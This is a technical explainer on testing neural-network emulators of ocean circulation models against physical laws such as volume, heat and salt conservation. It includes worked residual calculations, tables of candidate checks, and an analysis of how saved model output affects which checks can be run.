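# Checking neural-network surrogates of ocean circulation models against physical laws

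## Ocean circulation models, their neural surrogates and what a physical check is

An ocean circulation model is a computer program that calculates how seawater moves and how its temperature and salinity change. Forecasters use these models to predict currents and storm surges, and climate scientists use them to estimate how much heat the ocean will take up. Because the models are slow and need large computers, researchers have built neural surrogates, also called emulators, in the past few years. These are neural networks that learn from a circulation model's saved output and then produce similar output hundreds of times faster.

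The numerical model's arithmetic ensures that it conserves water, heat and salt, but the surrogate's arithmetic does not guarantee this. A physical check tests the surrogate's output against a law that real seawater obeys. It is useful in practice because it does not require a correct answer for comparison.

### The numerical model and its grid

A circulation model divides the ocean into cells, often hundreds along each horizontal direction and a dozen to several dozen layers deep. It starts from a known state and steps forward in time, updating the currents, temperature, salinity and free-surface elevation (the height of the sea surface above a fixed level, written ζ, or zeta). MOM6, NEMO, ROMS and MITgcm are widely used examples.

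Many of these models use the finite-volume method. They represent temperature in a cell as the average over the cell's volume, as *High-level, efficient ocean modeling at all scales with Oceananigans* (2025) explains for one recent model. They represent the current as a velocity on each face between two cells, a staggered layout that oceanographers call a C-grid. *An unstructured-grid, nonhydrostatic, GVC ocean model Part I* (2026) describes a model whose cells can have any number of sides, with scalars such as heat and salt at the centres and velocities on the edges.

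The equation for the sea surface is short. Silvestri, Campin and colleagues (2026), in *A conservative Runge–Kutta framework for nonlinear free-surface ocean models*, give it for an ocean without rain, evaporation or rivers; with ζ for the elevation it reads

∂ζ/∂t = −∇·U

where U is the transport, the horizontal current added up from the sea floor to the surface. If more water flows into a column than out of it, the surface rises. On the grid the right-hand side becomes a small sum, which *New Wine in an Old Bottle* (2026) writes out for a C-grid: multiply the transport through each of the four side faces by the length of that face, subtract what enters from what leaves, and divide by the area of the cell.

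The model conserves water because it calculates one flow through the face between two neighbouring cells during each time step, then subtracts that amount from one cell and adds it to the other. These exchanges cancel in the sum over all cells, so the total can change only through the sea surface, the sea floor, the coast or an open boundary. The same holds for heat and salt. The model still conserves these quantities when its estimate of a flow is wrong, because one cell loses exactly what the other gains.

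Surface waves travel at hundreds of metres per second while eddies evolve over days to weeks, so models commonly advance the sea surface separately from the slower interior, using many short substeps or an implicit solver. Silvestri and colleagues show that, with this split, the transport that moves heat and salt has to match the transport that moves the surface. Otherwise a perfectly uniform salinity would develop spurious patches. They correct the velocities at every stage of the time step so that the two transports agree.

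A model that keeps the ocean's total heat correct to rounding error can still put some of that heat at the wrong depth, because numerical schemes mix water that should stay separate. Silvestri and colleagues cite earlier work in which this spurious mixing was comparable to or larger than the physical mixing that the models include on purpose.

### How a surrogate learns from saved output

Dheeshjith, Subel and colleagues (2024) followed the usual procedure to build Samudra, a global surrogate for climate studies. They started with 65 years of output from OM4, the ocean component of a climate model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. The full output was too large to use, so they averaged it over five-day windows, reduced 75 layers to 19 depth levels, moved the velocities from the cell faces to the cell centres, and smoothed the quarter-degree grid onto a one-degree grid. This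 left 77 numbers at each point of the map: temperature, salinity and two velocity components at 19 depths, plus the sea surface height.

The network receives two consecutive five-day states, plus the surface wind stress and heat flux, and predicts the next two states. Training adjusts its 135 million parameters to reduce a loss, here the average squared difference between prediction and saved output. OM4 takes about eight days on 4,671 processor cores to simulate a century, while the faster of the two Samudra versions takes about 1.3 hours on a single graphics processor.

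This preparation makes the result harder to check, because the training data no longer contain the cell-face transports with which the numerical model closed its budgets at every short time step. Even OM4's saved fields, averaged and interpolated in this way, satisfy the sea-surface equation only approximately. The mismatch that remains in correct data is the residual floor, and any alarm threshold has to be above it.

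To forecast more than one step ahead, the user repeatedly feeds the surrogate's output back in as its next input, a process called a rollout. Errors feed back too, so developers train on short rollouts to expose the network to its own mistakes. These are still much shorter than the rollouts used in practice. Yuan, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *Samudra 2*, trained the successor model on rollouts of 40 days and tested it on rollouts of about eight years, or about 580 steps, so the training loss could not reflect errors that become serious only in the second year.

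Surrogates of this kind now cover areas from single estuaries to the whole globe. *Accelerate Coastal Ocean Circulation Model with AI Surrogate* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents one for a Florida estuary that returns any forecast that fails a water-budget check to ROMS. *CoastalBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a decade of model output on about six million cells for training other surrogates. For global forecasting, the Chinese surrogate Wenhai predicts daily means on a 1/12-degree grid up to 15 days ahead. *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* (Zu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates it alongside two regional surrogates under operational conditions. *Njord* (2026) adds ensembles, meaning many forecasts from one starting point, and ECMWF's *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS* (2026) describes a prototype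 that forecasts the atmosphere, waves, sea ice and surface ocean in one network. For climate, *SamudrACE* (Duncan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) couples Samudra to an atmospheric emulator and simulates about 1,500 years a day on one graphics processor, while Samudra 2 reaches quarter-degree resolution. Hybrids such as *HybridOM* (2026) combine a simplified physical core with a network that computes the rest.

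### Why a small average error does not imply conservation

The training loss adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the saved value of each variable in each cell, so it ignores whether an error is positive or negative. A forecast that is 0.01 °C too warm in every cell of the ocean has the same loss as one that is 0.01 °C too warm in half of the water and 0.01 °C too cold in the other half. The second forecast contains the right amount of heat, but the first contains too much. Warming a water column of average depth, about 3,700 m, by 0.01 °C takes roughly 150 million joules per square metre. Over one five-day step, that equals a surface heating of about 350 watts per square metre. For comparison, Dheeshjith and colleagues applied at most 1 watt per square metre of extra heating when they tested how Samudra responds to a warming climate.

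Drift that is small compared with ordinary forecast error can therefore be large in a heat budget. *HClimRep-Ocean* (2026) reports that over a 30-day rollout the global mean temperature of a new emulator drifted by at most 0.05 °C at any level in the top 450 m, one to two orders of magnitude less than the random errors. That is a good result for a forecast, but warming all of those levels by 0.05 °C would take about 35 watts per square metre of extra heat for the whole month.

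The loss also treats the variables separately. Sea surface height is one output channel and the currents are others, and no term compares the rise of the surface in a cell with the water that the predicted currents carry into it. The loss in Samudra 2 is still a weighted sum of separate squared errors, but it gives more weight to slowly changing channels so that the energetic surface does not dominate the deep ocean. This cut the squared error of the deep ocean's mean temperature roughly sevenfold, though a constant equal to the time mean would still have had a smaller error.

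A surrogate need not violate conservation badly, because it learns from the output of a model that conserves, and some of that behavior carries over. Dheeshjith and colleagues found salinity trends in Samudra seven to eight orders of magnitude smaller than the mean salinity, although they had not imposed conservation. But nobody can tell from the loss whether this will hold in the next forecast.

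### Three ways to judge a prediction

The most direct test compares the surrogate with the reference model, the numerical model whose output it learned to imitate. The difference between them is the field error. Developers can compute it for years of the reference model's output that they kept out of training, but for a new forecast they would have to run the slow reference model, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary.

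Comparing a forecast with observations tests it against the ocean itself, but drifting floats, surface buoys and satellite tracks sample only a small part of the water, and their data arrive after the fact. Developers often fill the gaps with an analysis, a gridded estimate that blends observations with a numerical model. An analysis may give an advantage to the model used to produce it. In the *Njord* evaluation, the numerical system GLO12 had the lowest error when the comparison used an analysis that GLO12's own forecasts had helped to produce.

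A physical check calculates whether a surrogate's prediction and its inputs, such as the starting state and the surface heat flux, are physically consistent. It needs neither the reference model nor observations, so it can be run in every cell at the time of the forecast. One surrogate can be more accurate than another but less consistent. Of the three that Zu and colleagues compared, the one with the smallest sea-level errors also had the least agreement between its sea level and currents.

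### Residual and field error

The number that a physical check produces is the residual: the amount by which a prediction fails to satisfy an equation. For the sea-surface equation over a time step Δt it is

r = (ζ₁ − ζ₀)/Δt + ∇·U

where ζ₀ is the known starting elevation, ζ₁ is the predicted elevation, and U is the predicted transport averaged over the step.

For example, a surrogate might predict that the surface of a cell 100 m on each side rises by 9 cm in a half-hour step. Its predicted currents bring in 0.4 cubic metres per second more than they take out, which accounts for a rise of only 7.2 cm. The unexplained 1.8 cm gives a residual of 0.00001 metres per second. This residual shows that the forecast contains an error, but not whether the error is in the elevation or the currents. If the reference model gives a rise of 9 cm, the elevation was right and the currents were wrong. If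 it gives 7.2 cm, the elevation was wrong.

If the surrogate predicts a rise of 7.2 cm with the same currents, while the reference model gives 5 cm, the residual is zero and the field error is 2.2 cm.

A forecast is the correct answer plus an error e. The equation is linear in ζ and U, and the correct answer has zero residual, so the forecast's residual equals the residual of e. The check therefore cannot detect an error that itself obeys the law, such as a spurious current that runs round a closed loop and brings no net water into any cell. Even a forecast of flat, motionless water in a closed basin conserves volume perfectly, whatever the real tide is doing.

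A correct forecast must therefore have a residual no larger than the residual floor, so a large residual proves an error. But a small residual is far from enough to show that a forecast is correct, because the check cannot detect errors that satisfy the equation.

### How surrogates go wrong

Four kinds of failure recur in the literature:

- Surrogates smooth out eddies and fronts: Yuan and colleagues found at every resolution a shortage of energy that grows toward small scales.
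- Long runs can drift or break down, as when a Samudra variant that followed the warming trend better became unstable after 50 years of climate-change forcing.
- Variables come to disagree with each other, and in the original Samudra bands from the east–west currents appeared in the temperature field 3,100 m down, where OM4 has almost no structure.
- Unfamiliar forcing weakens the response: Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, drove a surrogate trained on a pre-industrial climate with conditions from 6,000 years ago, and it reproduced the pattern of seasonal change in the upper Pacific at about two-thirds of the right strength.

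A conservation check is poorly suited to detecting the smoothing. Training on squared error pushes a network toward the average of the outcomes its inputs allow, and an average of states that each conserve water also conserves water, because the law is linear. A network that minimised its loss perfectly would give blurred eddies and a volume residual of zero. Real networks don't reach that minimum, so their residuals are not zero, but the size of the residual is a poor measure of the blur.

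A response that is too weak can be easier to catch when the forcing is known. In Samudra's warming experiments, the simulated ocean's heat content rose too little for the surface heating that Dheeshjith and colleagues applied. Comparing the heat added with the rise in heat content reveals the shortfall.

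## Choosing which physical laws to check

Samudra's developers could make the heat comparison in its warming experiments because they knew the surface heating and had the temperature at every depth. Many surrogates save less data. Choosing a check therefore requires knowing what a violation would prove and whether the saved files contain enough data to calculate the violation.

### What a violation proves

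Water volume, heat and salt obey conservation laws. A residual above the floor means either that the prediction is wrong or that the budget is missing a term. For example, rain at 10 mm an hour adds 5 mm of water in half an hour, which a volume check without rainfall would count as an error.

The law must also be one that the reference model obeys. Real seawater conserves mass and expands when it warms. ECCO, a NASA-supported project that fits MITgcm to ocean observations, uses a version of the model that conserves volume instead, so warming does not raise the simulated sea surface.

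A surrogate that closes one budget may still violate others. *FloeNet (2026)* presents a sea-ice emulator that conserves ice mass. Its mass budget would still close if the network predicted more ice growth than the heat flux at the base of the ice allows, and only a heat budget would reveal that error.

Geostrophic balance relates the slope of the sea surface to the current, but it holds only for large, slow flows away from the equator. Tides, friction and strong winds all break it in the real ocean, so a single cell out of balance is weak evidence of an error in the surrogate. A better test is whether the surrogate departs from balance more than its reference model does in the same region and season.

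Hydrostatic balance, in which the pressure at any depth equals the weight per unit area of the water above, holds widely and fails mainly in motions about as tall as they are wide. It is rarely worth checking in a surrogate, because hydrostatic models such as the one Silvestri and colleagues describe use this equation to calculate pressure from density, and most surrogates do not predict pressure.

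Bounds limit a single value or profile. Ice thickness and salinity cannot be negative, so a negative value in any cell is an error, and finding it requires no forcing data or neighbouring cells. A violated bound also shows which variable is wrong, which a failed budget check does not.

Stable density is a less strict bound because, when the surface cools, the top water can become denser than the water below it for a few hours before it sinks. Measurements need some tolerance too. In 2011, the *Argo data management quality control manual* by Wong, Keeley and Carval added a threshold of 0.03 kg per cubic metre to the density test for Argo's drifting floats.

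The usual temperature and salinity limits are wide. Euro-Argo, the European part of the Argo float programme, lists temperatures of −2.5 to 40 °C and salinities of 2 to 41 as valid. MOM6 has an optional check on its surface values, with default limits of 20 m for sea level, 45 for salinity and −2.1 to 45 °C for temperature. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, turns the check on for its MOM6 hurricane forecasts but loosens the limits to 50 m, 75 and −3 to 55 °C, which only a run that is already failing would cross.

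Limits set from the reference model's own extremes for each place and month would catch more errors, though they could falsely flag a record storm surge. The limits need to vary by place in any case, because river water in an estuary is often fresher than Euro-Argo's minimum salinity.

Mixing gives a tighter bound on tracers such as salinity. Evaporation and rain change salinity at the surface, but below it currents and mixing can only blend existing water. Silvestri and colleagues show that, with a suitable advection scheme, one of their time-stepping methods keeps each new tracer value within the range of the old ones. A rollout that produces a salinity of 37 at 3,000 m, where nothing nearby exceeds 35, is wrong even though 37 is ordinary at the surface of the Mediterranean.

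The table lists the main candidates. For a regional surrogate, every budget also needs the flow through the open boundaries.

| Law | Variables needed | Time sampling needed | Does it hold exactly? | Errors it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water volume | Sea level, currents at all depths, water depth, rain, evaporation, rivers | Sea level at the start and end of the interval; transports averaged between them | Yes, if the reference model conserves volume | Spurious currents that bring no net water into any cell |
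| Heat | Temperature at all depths, cell thickness, surface heat flux; heat transports for a single cell | As for volume; daily means can serve for whole-ocean totals over a month or more | Yes | Heat in the wrong place, if the check covers only the total |
| Salt | Salinity at all depths, cell thickness, salt exchanged with sea ice; salt transports for a single cell | As for heat | Yes | Salt in the wrong place, if the check covers only the total |
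| Geostrophic balance | Sea level and surface currents | Daily means | No, only for large, slow flows away from the equator | A misplaced eddy whose currents match its sea level |
| Hydrostatic balance | Pressure, temperature, salinity | Any | Nearly, except in steep or rapidly sinking motions | A wrong density with a matching pressure |
| Stable density | Temperature and salinity at several depths | Snapshots or daily means | Nearly; brief overturning is real | Uniform warming, smoothed eddies |
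| Plausible ranges | The variable itself | Any | Yes, if the limits are wide enough | Any error inside the range |
| No negative ice thickness | Ice thickness | Any | Yes | Ice that is too thick or too thin |

### Why saved output decides the choice

A budget compares a change with the flows that caused it, so it needs the state at two instants and the average flow between them. ECCO's *Global Heat Budget Closure* takes the change in temperature from monthly snapshots and the heat flows from monthly means. For the volume budget, ECCO supplies 288 monthly means and 289 snapshots of sea level, so every month has a snapshot at its start and its end. With the right terms saved, the change and the flows agree very closely. In an example from ECCO (2019) for one surface cell in the equatorial Pacific, the residual varied only about five millionths as much as the rate of temperature change.

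Most surrogates predict time averages, not snapshots. The difference between Monday's mean sea level and Tuesday's depends on the flow during both days, most strongly on the flow around the midnight between them. A daily mean current weights all hours of its day equally, so even perfect daily means leave a residual when the change in sea level is checked against the flow. Zu and colleagues say they could not extend their evaluation to conservation of mass because of the daily means and the lack of vertical velocity.

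Calculating how much heat or water passes between layers requires the vertical velocity, which can be inferred from the horizontal currents by assuming that water is conserved. *Data-driven global ocean model resolving ocean-atmosphere coupling dynamics* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this for KIST-Ocean, a global surrogate that predicts five-day means. Conservation then cannot serve as a check on the interior cells, because the inferred velocity makes the volume residual of each one zero whatever the currents are. The only remaining test of conservation is whether the water arriving at the top matches the rise of the sea surface, and KIST-Ocean does not predict sea level.

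The horizontal velocities saved in a file can also differ from those that carried the heat and salt. In the model of Silvestri and colleagues, a corrected velocity carries heat and salt, and it differs from the velocity at the end of the time step, which may be the only one saved. ECCO therefore provides velocities already multiplied by the open fraction of each cell face and by the stretching of the cell as the surface rises.

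To compare its model's sea level with observations, ECCO corrects it for global changes in density, for air pressure and for the weight of floating ice. A surrogate trained on the corrected sea level will fail a volume check until someone removes the corrections.

Surface fluxes rule out heat budgets for many surrogates. The three that Zu and colleagues tested differ widely:

- Wenhai receives atmospheric forecasts for the whole forecast period, and standard formulas convert them into fluxes.
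- ST-base receives only air temperature and wind from the week before the forecast starts.
- Skyocean receives no atmospheric data.

A user could take fluxes for the other two networks from a separate weather forecast, but their predictions did not depend on those fluxes. A mismatch between the fluxes and the predictions would then show mainly that the networks lacked information.

*Skillful Global Ocean Emulation and the Role of Correlation-Aware Loss (2026)* describes a surrogate that receives atmospheric variables but not the constants needed to convert them into exact fluxes. The surrogate also stops at a depth of 500 m, so the heat that crosses that level is unknown. Checking salt conservation requires less information about the surface. As ECCO's *Salt, Salinity and Freshwater Budgets* explains, the salt budget counts only the mass of salt, so rain changes the salinity but not the total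 mass of salt.

Regional surrogates have open edges, so their heat budgets depend on the currents that cross those edges. Suppose a current carrying 20 million cubic metres a second, roughly the size of the Kuroshio, enters the part of the northwestern Pacific that Zu and colleagues studied. A 1 °C error in the inflow temperature used to compute the budget would be equivalent to a surface heating of about 10 watts per square metre over the whole region.

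### Tests with predictable answers

A developer can also choose the input so that theory gives the answer in advance. Cherian (2025), in *Property Testing for Ocean Models*, borrows this idea from software engineering, where a programmer states a property that every correct output must have, and a program generates many inputs to look for violations. For example, sorting an already sorted list must leave it unchanged. Cherian proposes the tests for numerical models and has not yet implemented them, but several also apply to surrogates.

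Some properties, such as the total volume of a closed basin, are invariants, which must stay the same throughout a run. A balanced flow must also remain balanced. One test starts the model from a circular eddy, with the sea-surface slope calculated to hold it in geostrophic balance. The eddy should persist without shedding waves.

Checking a symmetry means comparing two runs. The ocean model MOM6 has a test that rotates its grid by 90 degrees and checks whether the answers change, and another that does the same after rescaling its units by powers of two. A surrogate that has learned the Earth's coastlines in a fixed orientation would fail the rotation test for that reason alone, so the failure would be little evidence that its physics is wrong.

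Mirror symmetry in a simple basin is a fairer check. *Online learning in idealized ocean gyres (2024)* describes numerical models that use a neural network to represent the effect of unresolved eddies. In the reference model, swapping east and west in a solution and reversing the signs of quantities such as the rotation of the flow gives another valid solution. The models with the network did not generalize to the mirrored case.

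A third group of tests adds energy to the model. A mound of water or a burst of wind sends out waves, and the remaining flow should settle into balance. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model (2023)* reports this kind of adjustment in the atmospheric network Pangu-Weather, which started with a disturbed pressure pattern and no wind and developed matching winds in about six hours.

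Kim and colleagues ran the fullest version for the ocean. They applied a westerly wind burst to KIST-Ocean for a single five-day step and subtracted a control run without it. The thermocline, the layer where temperature falls quickly with depth, then showed one wave travelling east along the equator and a slower one, a Rossby wave, travelling west. Theory gives the speed of long Rossby waves as

c = −βc₀²/f²

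where f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at a given latitude, β is the rate at which f changes northward, and c₀ is the speed of waves on the thermocline. The minus sign means westward. Cherian suggests doubling β and checking that the speed doubles, but a surrogate has no setting for β. Kim and colleagues moved the wind burst instead, to 12 latitudes with 36 starting dates each. In these 432 runs the waves slowed toward higher latitudes, close to the theoretical values, and travelled faster in the Southern Hemisphere, where the thermocline is deeper.

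These are the strongest results of this kind for an ocean surrogate, though Kim and colleagues call them qualitative and ask for more quantitative tests. A response pattern in the right place can be weak evidence. Subel and Zanna compared their emulator with a simple local, linear response to the surface forcing. In the part of the Southern Ocean with the strongest heating signal, the simple response matched the reference pattern as well as the emulator did, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.80, but it recovered only 0.29 of the amplitude, against 0.87 for the emulator. A response test should therefore check size and depth as well as pattern.

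Cherian worries about how much computing long test runs need, which matters far less for a surrogate. The harder problem is that a square basin or an isolated eddy may be unlike anything in the training data. A surrogate may therefore fail these tests but still obey the physical laws in ordinary forecasts, and passing does not guarantee that its next forecast will obey them. Property tests are best run before a surrogate goes into use, with residual checks on each forecast afterwards.

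### Two surrogates worked through

A coastal surrogate that predicts currents and sea level every half hour, but not temperature or salinity, can't be checked against laws for heat, salt or density. Geostrophic balance is a poor choice in a shallow estuary, where tides and friction dominate. Conservation of water volume is the obvious check, and half-hourly output is frequent enough for it. The main tide has a period of about 12.4 hours, so averaging the transports at the two ends of a half-hour step underestimates the rise it causes by only about 0.5%. For a tide that rises 25 cm in half an hour, the residual would be just over 1 mm.

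To check that the surrogate conserves water volume, the developer needs the water depth, the river inflow and any heavy rain, and should skip cells on the open boundary unless the flow through it is known. Checking that sea level stays within a range taken from the reference model's largest surges takes almost no extra work. A good property test before release is to start with a mound of water on a calm bay 5 m deep, which should spread at about 7 metres per second and reach 13 km in the first half hour.

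For a global surrogate on a 1/12-degree grid with daily means of temperature, salinity, currents and sea level, the residual from a volume check would mostly reflect how the data were prepared, even though sea level and currents are both available. The cells are about 9 km wide and the water is often 4,000 m deep. If the depth-averaged currents through two opposite faces differ by 1 millimetre per second, the volume budget implies that the surface rises by about 37 m in a day. Averaging and interpolation alone can easily produce a current error of that size.

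Checks of density layering and geostrophic balance suit this surrogate much better. Both work with daily means and need no forcing data, so they can run on every forecast along with the range checks. None of these checks would detect a warming of the whole ocean by 0.05 °C, because a nearly uniform change barely alters the layering or the slope of the sea surface. A heat budget would detect it. Over a month, the half-day uncertainty at each end matters little, so daily means are adequate for the global total if the surrogate covers the full depth and its developers save the surface heat fluxes that drove it.

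## Checking that water volume is conserved

A coastal surrogate that predicts sea level and currents every half hour provides nearly all the data needed to check that volume is conserved, and the calculation takes a few lines of code. Finding the residual that a correct forecast would have is harder, but that number is needed to interpret the result.

### The budget of one water column

In a map cell of area A, the sea floor lies a depth h below the fixed reference level and the surface stands ζ above that level, so the column of water under the cell has a volume of A(h + ζ) cubic metres. Since h does not change, the volume grows at the rate A ∂ζ/∂t.

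Water enters and leaves through the four sides. If a side is L metres wide, the water there is D metres deep and the current averages u metres per second from floor to surface, then L × D × u cubic metres pass through it each second. Rain and rivers add water and evaporation removes it. With Q for their combined contribution, the law is

A ∂ζ/∂t = inflow through the sides − outflow through the sides + Q

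Shchepetkin and McWilliams (2004), in *The regional oceanic modeling system (ROMS)*, derive the version that ROMS uses from the budget of a single grid box, whose volume changes by whatever flows through its six faces. When they add up the boxes in a column, the flow out of the top of each box cancels the flow into the bottom of the box above. No water crosses the sea floor, and the top of the highest box moves with the sea surface, so only the side faces remain. Without Q, the result is

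ζ₁ = ζ₀ − (Δt/A)(U_E − U_W + V_N − V_S)

where U_E and U_W are the transports through the eastern and western faces, positive toward the east, and V_N and V_S are those through the northern and southern faces, positive toward the north. Each is a sum over all layers. Moving everything to one side, dividing by Δt and including Q gives the residual:

r = (ζ₁ − ζ₀)/Δt + (U_E − U_W + V_N − V_S − Q)/A

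The residual r is the speed, in metres per second, at which the surface rises beyond what the flows explain. A positive r means the forecast contains water with no source, and a negative r means water has vanished. The check does not use the vertical velocity, so a surrogate's errors in it cannot affect the result.

### A missing minus sign

Many papers write the flow through the sides as an integral of u·n around the edge of the cell, where n is the outward-pointing unit vector. Because u·n is positive where water leaves, the integral needs a minus sign in the equation for volume change. In their Florida study, Xu and colleagues define n as pointing outward but print the equation without the minus sign. They describe the term as water flowing into the column, so the mistake may be only in the printed formula. Haidvogel, in *The Regional Ocean Modeling System*, gives the ROMS equation with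 the same minus sign as Shchepetkin and McWilliams.

Someone who copied the printed formula into code might not notice the sign error. In a perfect forecast the two terms would add instead of cancelling, so the residual would be twice the rate at which the surface rises or falls. An otherwise perfect forecast with every current reversed would have a residual of zero. For a twice-daily tide that rises and falls 0.3 m about its mean level, the perfect forecast's residual would peak at about 8 × 10⁻⁵ m/s, well below the 5 × 10⁻⁴ m/s that Xu and colleagues accept.

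The printed equation also adds up water over the whole cell, which gives cubic metres per second. Dividing by the cell's area gives metres per second, the unit Xu and colleagues use for their thresholds.

### What a small velocity error does

For example, water might enter a square cell 100 m wide and 5 m deep from the west at 0.21 m/s and leave to the east at 0.20 m/s, with no flow through the other two sides. The inflow is 0.21 × 5 × 100 = 105 cubic metres per second and the outflow is 100. The extra 5 cubic metres per second spread over 10,000 square metres, so the surface should rise at 5 × 10⁻⁴ m/s, or 0.9 m in half an hour.

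No ordinary tide does that. The 0.3 m tide rises at no more than about 4 × 10⁻⁵ m/s, or 7.6 cm in half an hour. A difference of less than 1 millimetre per second between the currents on opposite sides of this cell is enough to produce that rise. Even if a surrogate gets both currents right to within 5%, the sea-level change calculated from them can therefore be more than ten times too large.

Xu and colleagues report velocity errors much larger than a millimetre per second. In 12-hour forecasts, their surrogate had a root-mean-square error of 0.029 m/s in one horizontal component of the current, 0.026 m/s in the other, and 7 cm in sea level. If the velocity errors on the four faces of the example cell were independent of each other and the same at every depth, they would produce a typical residual of about 3 × 10⁻³ m/s. Independent sea-level errors in two successive snapshots would produce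 about 6 × 10⁻⁵ m/s, roughly a fiftieth of that. In a shallow estuary with half-hourly output, the residual therefore mostly reflects errors in the currents.

Errors on neighbouring faces are seldom independent, and the residual depends only on their difference. If both currents are 3 cm/s too fast, the extra inflow and outflow cancel and the residual stays the same. If one is 1 cm/s too fast and the other is correct, the residual is 5 × 10⁻⁴ m/s. The check therefore responds strongly to errors that vary from cell to cell and weakly to errors shared by many cells, even when the shared errors are larger.

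Fine grids amplify this roughness, because the residual from a given mismatch is the mismatch times the depth divided by the cell width. The *CoastalBench* data from Xu and colleagues have cells about 300 m wide offshore and about 1 m wide in some inlets. In water 5 m deep, a mismatch of 1 cm/s gives a residual of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ m/s in a 300 m cell and 5 × 10⁻² m/s in a 1 m cell. The latter is equivalent to 90 m of sea-level rise in half an hour. If the surrogate's error varies smoothly, the mismatch will be smaller between faces 1 m apart than between faces 300 m apart, which offsets the effect, but random noise from one cell to the next does not shrink with the cell.

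A plain average of the residual over all cells can depend mostly on a few tiny cells in the inlets. Weighting each cell by its area prevents this. The average should exclude land cells, because their zero residuals pull it toward zero.

Adding up the budget over a block of cells reduces the noise further, because flows between cells inside the block cancel and only the flows through its outer edge remain. Numerical models conserve volume through this cancellation, and *Learning Under Laws* (Singha, 2025) applies it to neural networks. It works only if the code uses the same transport for a face in both of the cells that share it. If the errors on different faces are independent, the residual per unit area is about 30 times smaller for a block of 10 by 10 cells than for a single cell. A tidal signal hidden by noise at 100 m can then be visible at 1 km. But a block total will miss errors that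 only move water from one cell of the block to another.

### Why the reference model's own output fails the check

ROMS conserves water to within rounding error while it runs, but for several reasons the residual r computed from its saved fields is not zero.

Most surrogates train on velocities at the centres of cells, but the check needs velocities on the faces. Xu and colleagues compute each centre velocity by averaging the velocities on two opposite faces. Averaging neighbouring centres does not recover the original face velocities, because each new one is half the old value plus a quarter of the old value on each neighbouring face. This smooths the east–west current in the east–west direction and the north–south current in the north–south direction, so currents that had balanced exactly no longer do.

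The effect can be large, for example in a row of slow eddies, each 1 km long and 400 m wide, with currents of up to 0.1 m/s, in water 5 m deep on a 100 m grid. The true flow brings no net water into any cell, but after the velocities are interpolated to the cell centres and back, the residual reaches 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ m/s. This is more than four times the fastest rate at which the tide rises.

The check also needs the water depth at each face. If the water is 4.9 m deep at one face and 5.1 m at the other, a current of constant transport slows from 0.204 to 0.196 m/s as it crosses the cell. Using a depth of 5 m for both faces gives a residual of 4 × 10⁻⁴ m/s even when the forecast is correct. Transport through a face next to land must be zero, which averaging does not guarantee.

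*Discretize first, filter next* (2024) describes turbulence simulations in which researchers averaged velocities from a fine grid to a coarse one. Averaging over cell faces gave a typical divergence (the net outflow per unit volume) of about 10⁻⁴, which they attribute to single-precision arithmetic. Averaging the same simulation over cell volumes gave about 10⁻¹, a thousand times more.

*Estimating Vertical Ocean Velocity from Horizontal Currents* (2026) reports a similar test on CROCO, an ocean model that calculates vertical velocity from the water budget and so conserves volume exactly on its own grid. Interpolating the output to fixed depths and taking numerical derivatives left a divergence of about 10⁻⁶ per second at each grid point, although the average over all points was close to zero. In a column 1,000 m deep, errors of that size would add up to a vertical velocity error of 10⁻³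 m/s, or 86 m a day, if they all had the same sign, but would partly cancel if their signs varied with depth.

Saved files also omit most of what happened between snapshots. In each long time step, ROMS advances the sea surface through many short substeps and then averages over them. Shchepetkin and McWilliams use one set of weights to average the elevation and current at the end of the step, and another to compute the transport that exactly accounts for the change in elevation. A velocity snapshot contains the current at the end of the step, so it does not close the volume budget exactly, even over a single time step. Similarly, the sea-surface routine in MOM6 returns volume flows averaged over the long step, according to documentation from NCAR, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research.

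Half an hour is short compared with the period of the main tide, but water in a bay can slosh back and forth much faster. If the oscillation has a period of two hours, averaging the currents at the start and end of a half-hour interval underestimates the true average by about a fifth. If the period is one hour, the two currents are equal and opposite, so their average is always zero.

Thyng, Kobashi and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of offline passive tracer advection in the Regional Ocean Modeling System*, measured how much information is lost between snapshots in a related use of saved output. They simulated a patch of dye in a ROMS model of the northern Gulf of Mexico with a 20-second time step, then repeated the dye simulation using only the saved fields. After 14 days the skill score, where 100% means an exact match, was 99.6% with snapshots up to 2.8 hours apart, 93.7% at 11 hours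 and 79.6% at 28 hours. Dye that started at a depth of 800 m was more sensitive, scoring about 70% with snapshots 5.5 hours apart. These runs conserved the total amount of dye, so the errors were in the dye's location. The results are for one region and one numerical scheme, and an estuary with strong tides would need more frequent snapshots.

The layers also move. In ROMS, every layer stretches by the factor 1 + ζ/h as the surface rises. When the surface is 0.3 m above its mean level, transports calculated from the resting layer thickness are 6% too small in water 5 m deep and 23% too small in water 1 m deep. Much of this error cancels between opposite faces, and the remainder depends mainly on the slope of the surface.

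Rounding adds further error. Ocean models calculate with 64-bit numbers, but POP, another ocean model, saves everything except its restart files as 32-bit numbers by default, according to NCAR's *Model diagnostics and output*. The 32-bit form is precise enough for this check, but Xu and colleagues convert their training data to 16-bit numbers, which store a current between 0.5 and 1 m/s in steps of about 0.5 mm/s. At that precision, rounding on opposite faces of the example cell can produce a residual of up to 2 × 10⁻⁵ m/s, half the peak rate of the tide.

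Finally, the budget may lack a term. The *CoastalBench* region receives three rivers, and its data include river inflow and rainfall. Suppose a river delivers 50 cubic metres per second to one 100 m cell and the check omits this inflow. Water then flows out of the cell toward the sea without lowering the surface, and the residual is 5 × 10⁻³ m/s, ten times the value in the worked example.

The table gives the approximate sizes for a correct forecast in the example cell, which is 100 m wide and 5 m deep. For comparison, the 0.3 m tide rises no faster than 4 × 10⁻⁵ m/s.

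| Cause | Illustrative case | Residual (m/s) | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocities moved to cell centres | Row of eddies with 0.1 m/s currents | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Save transports on the faces |
| Wrong depth at the faces | Depths differ by 20 cm, check uses one value | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Use the reference model's face depths |
| Half-hourly snapshots | Main tide, 0.3 m | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | None needed |
| Half-hourly snapshots | Two-hour oscillation, 5 cm | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | Save transports averaged between snapshots |
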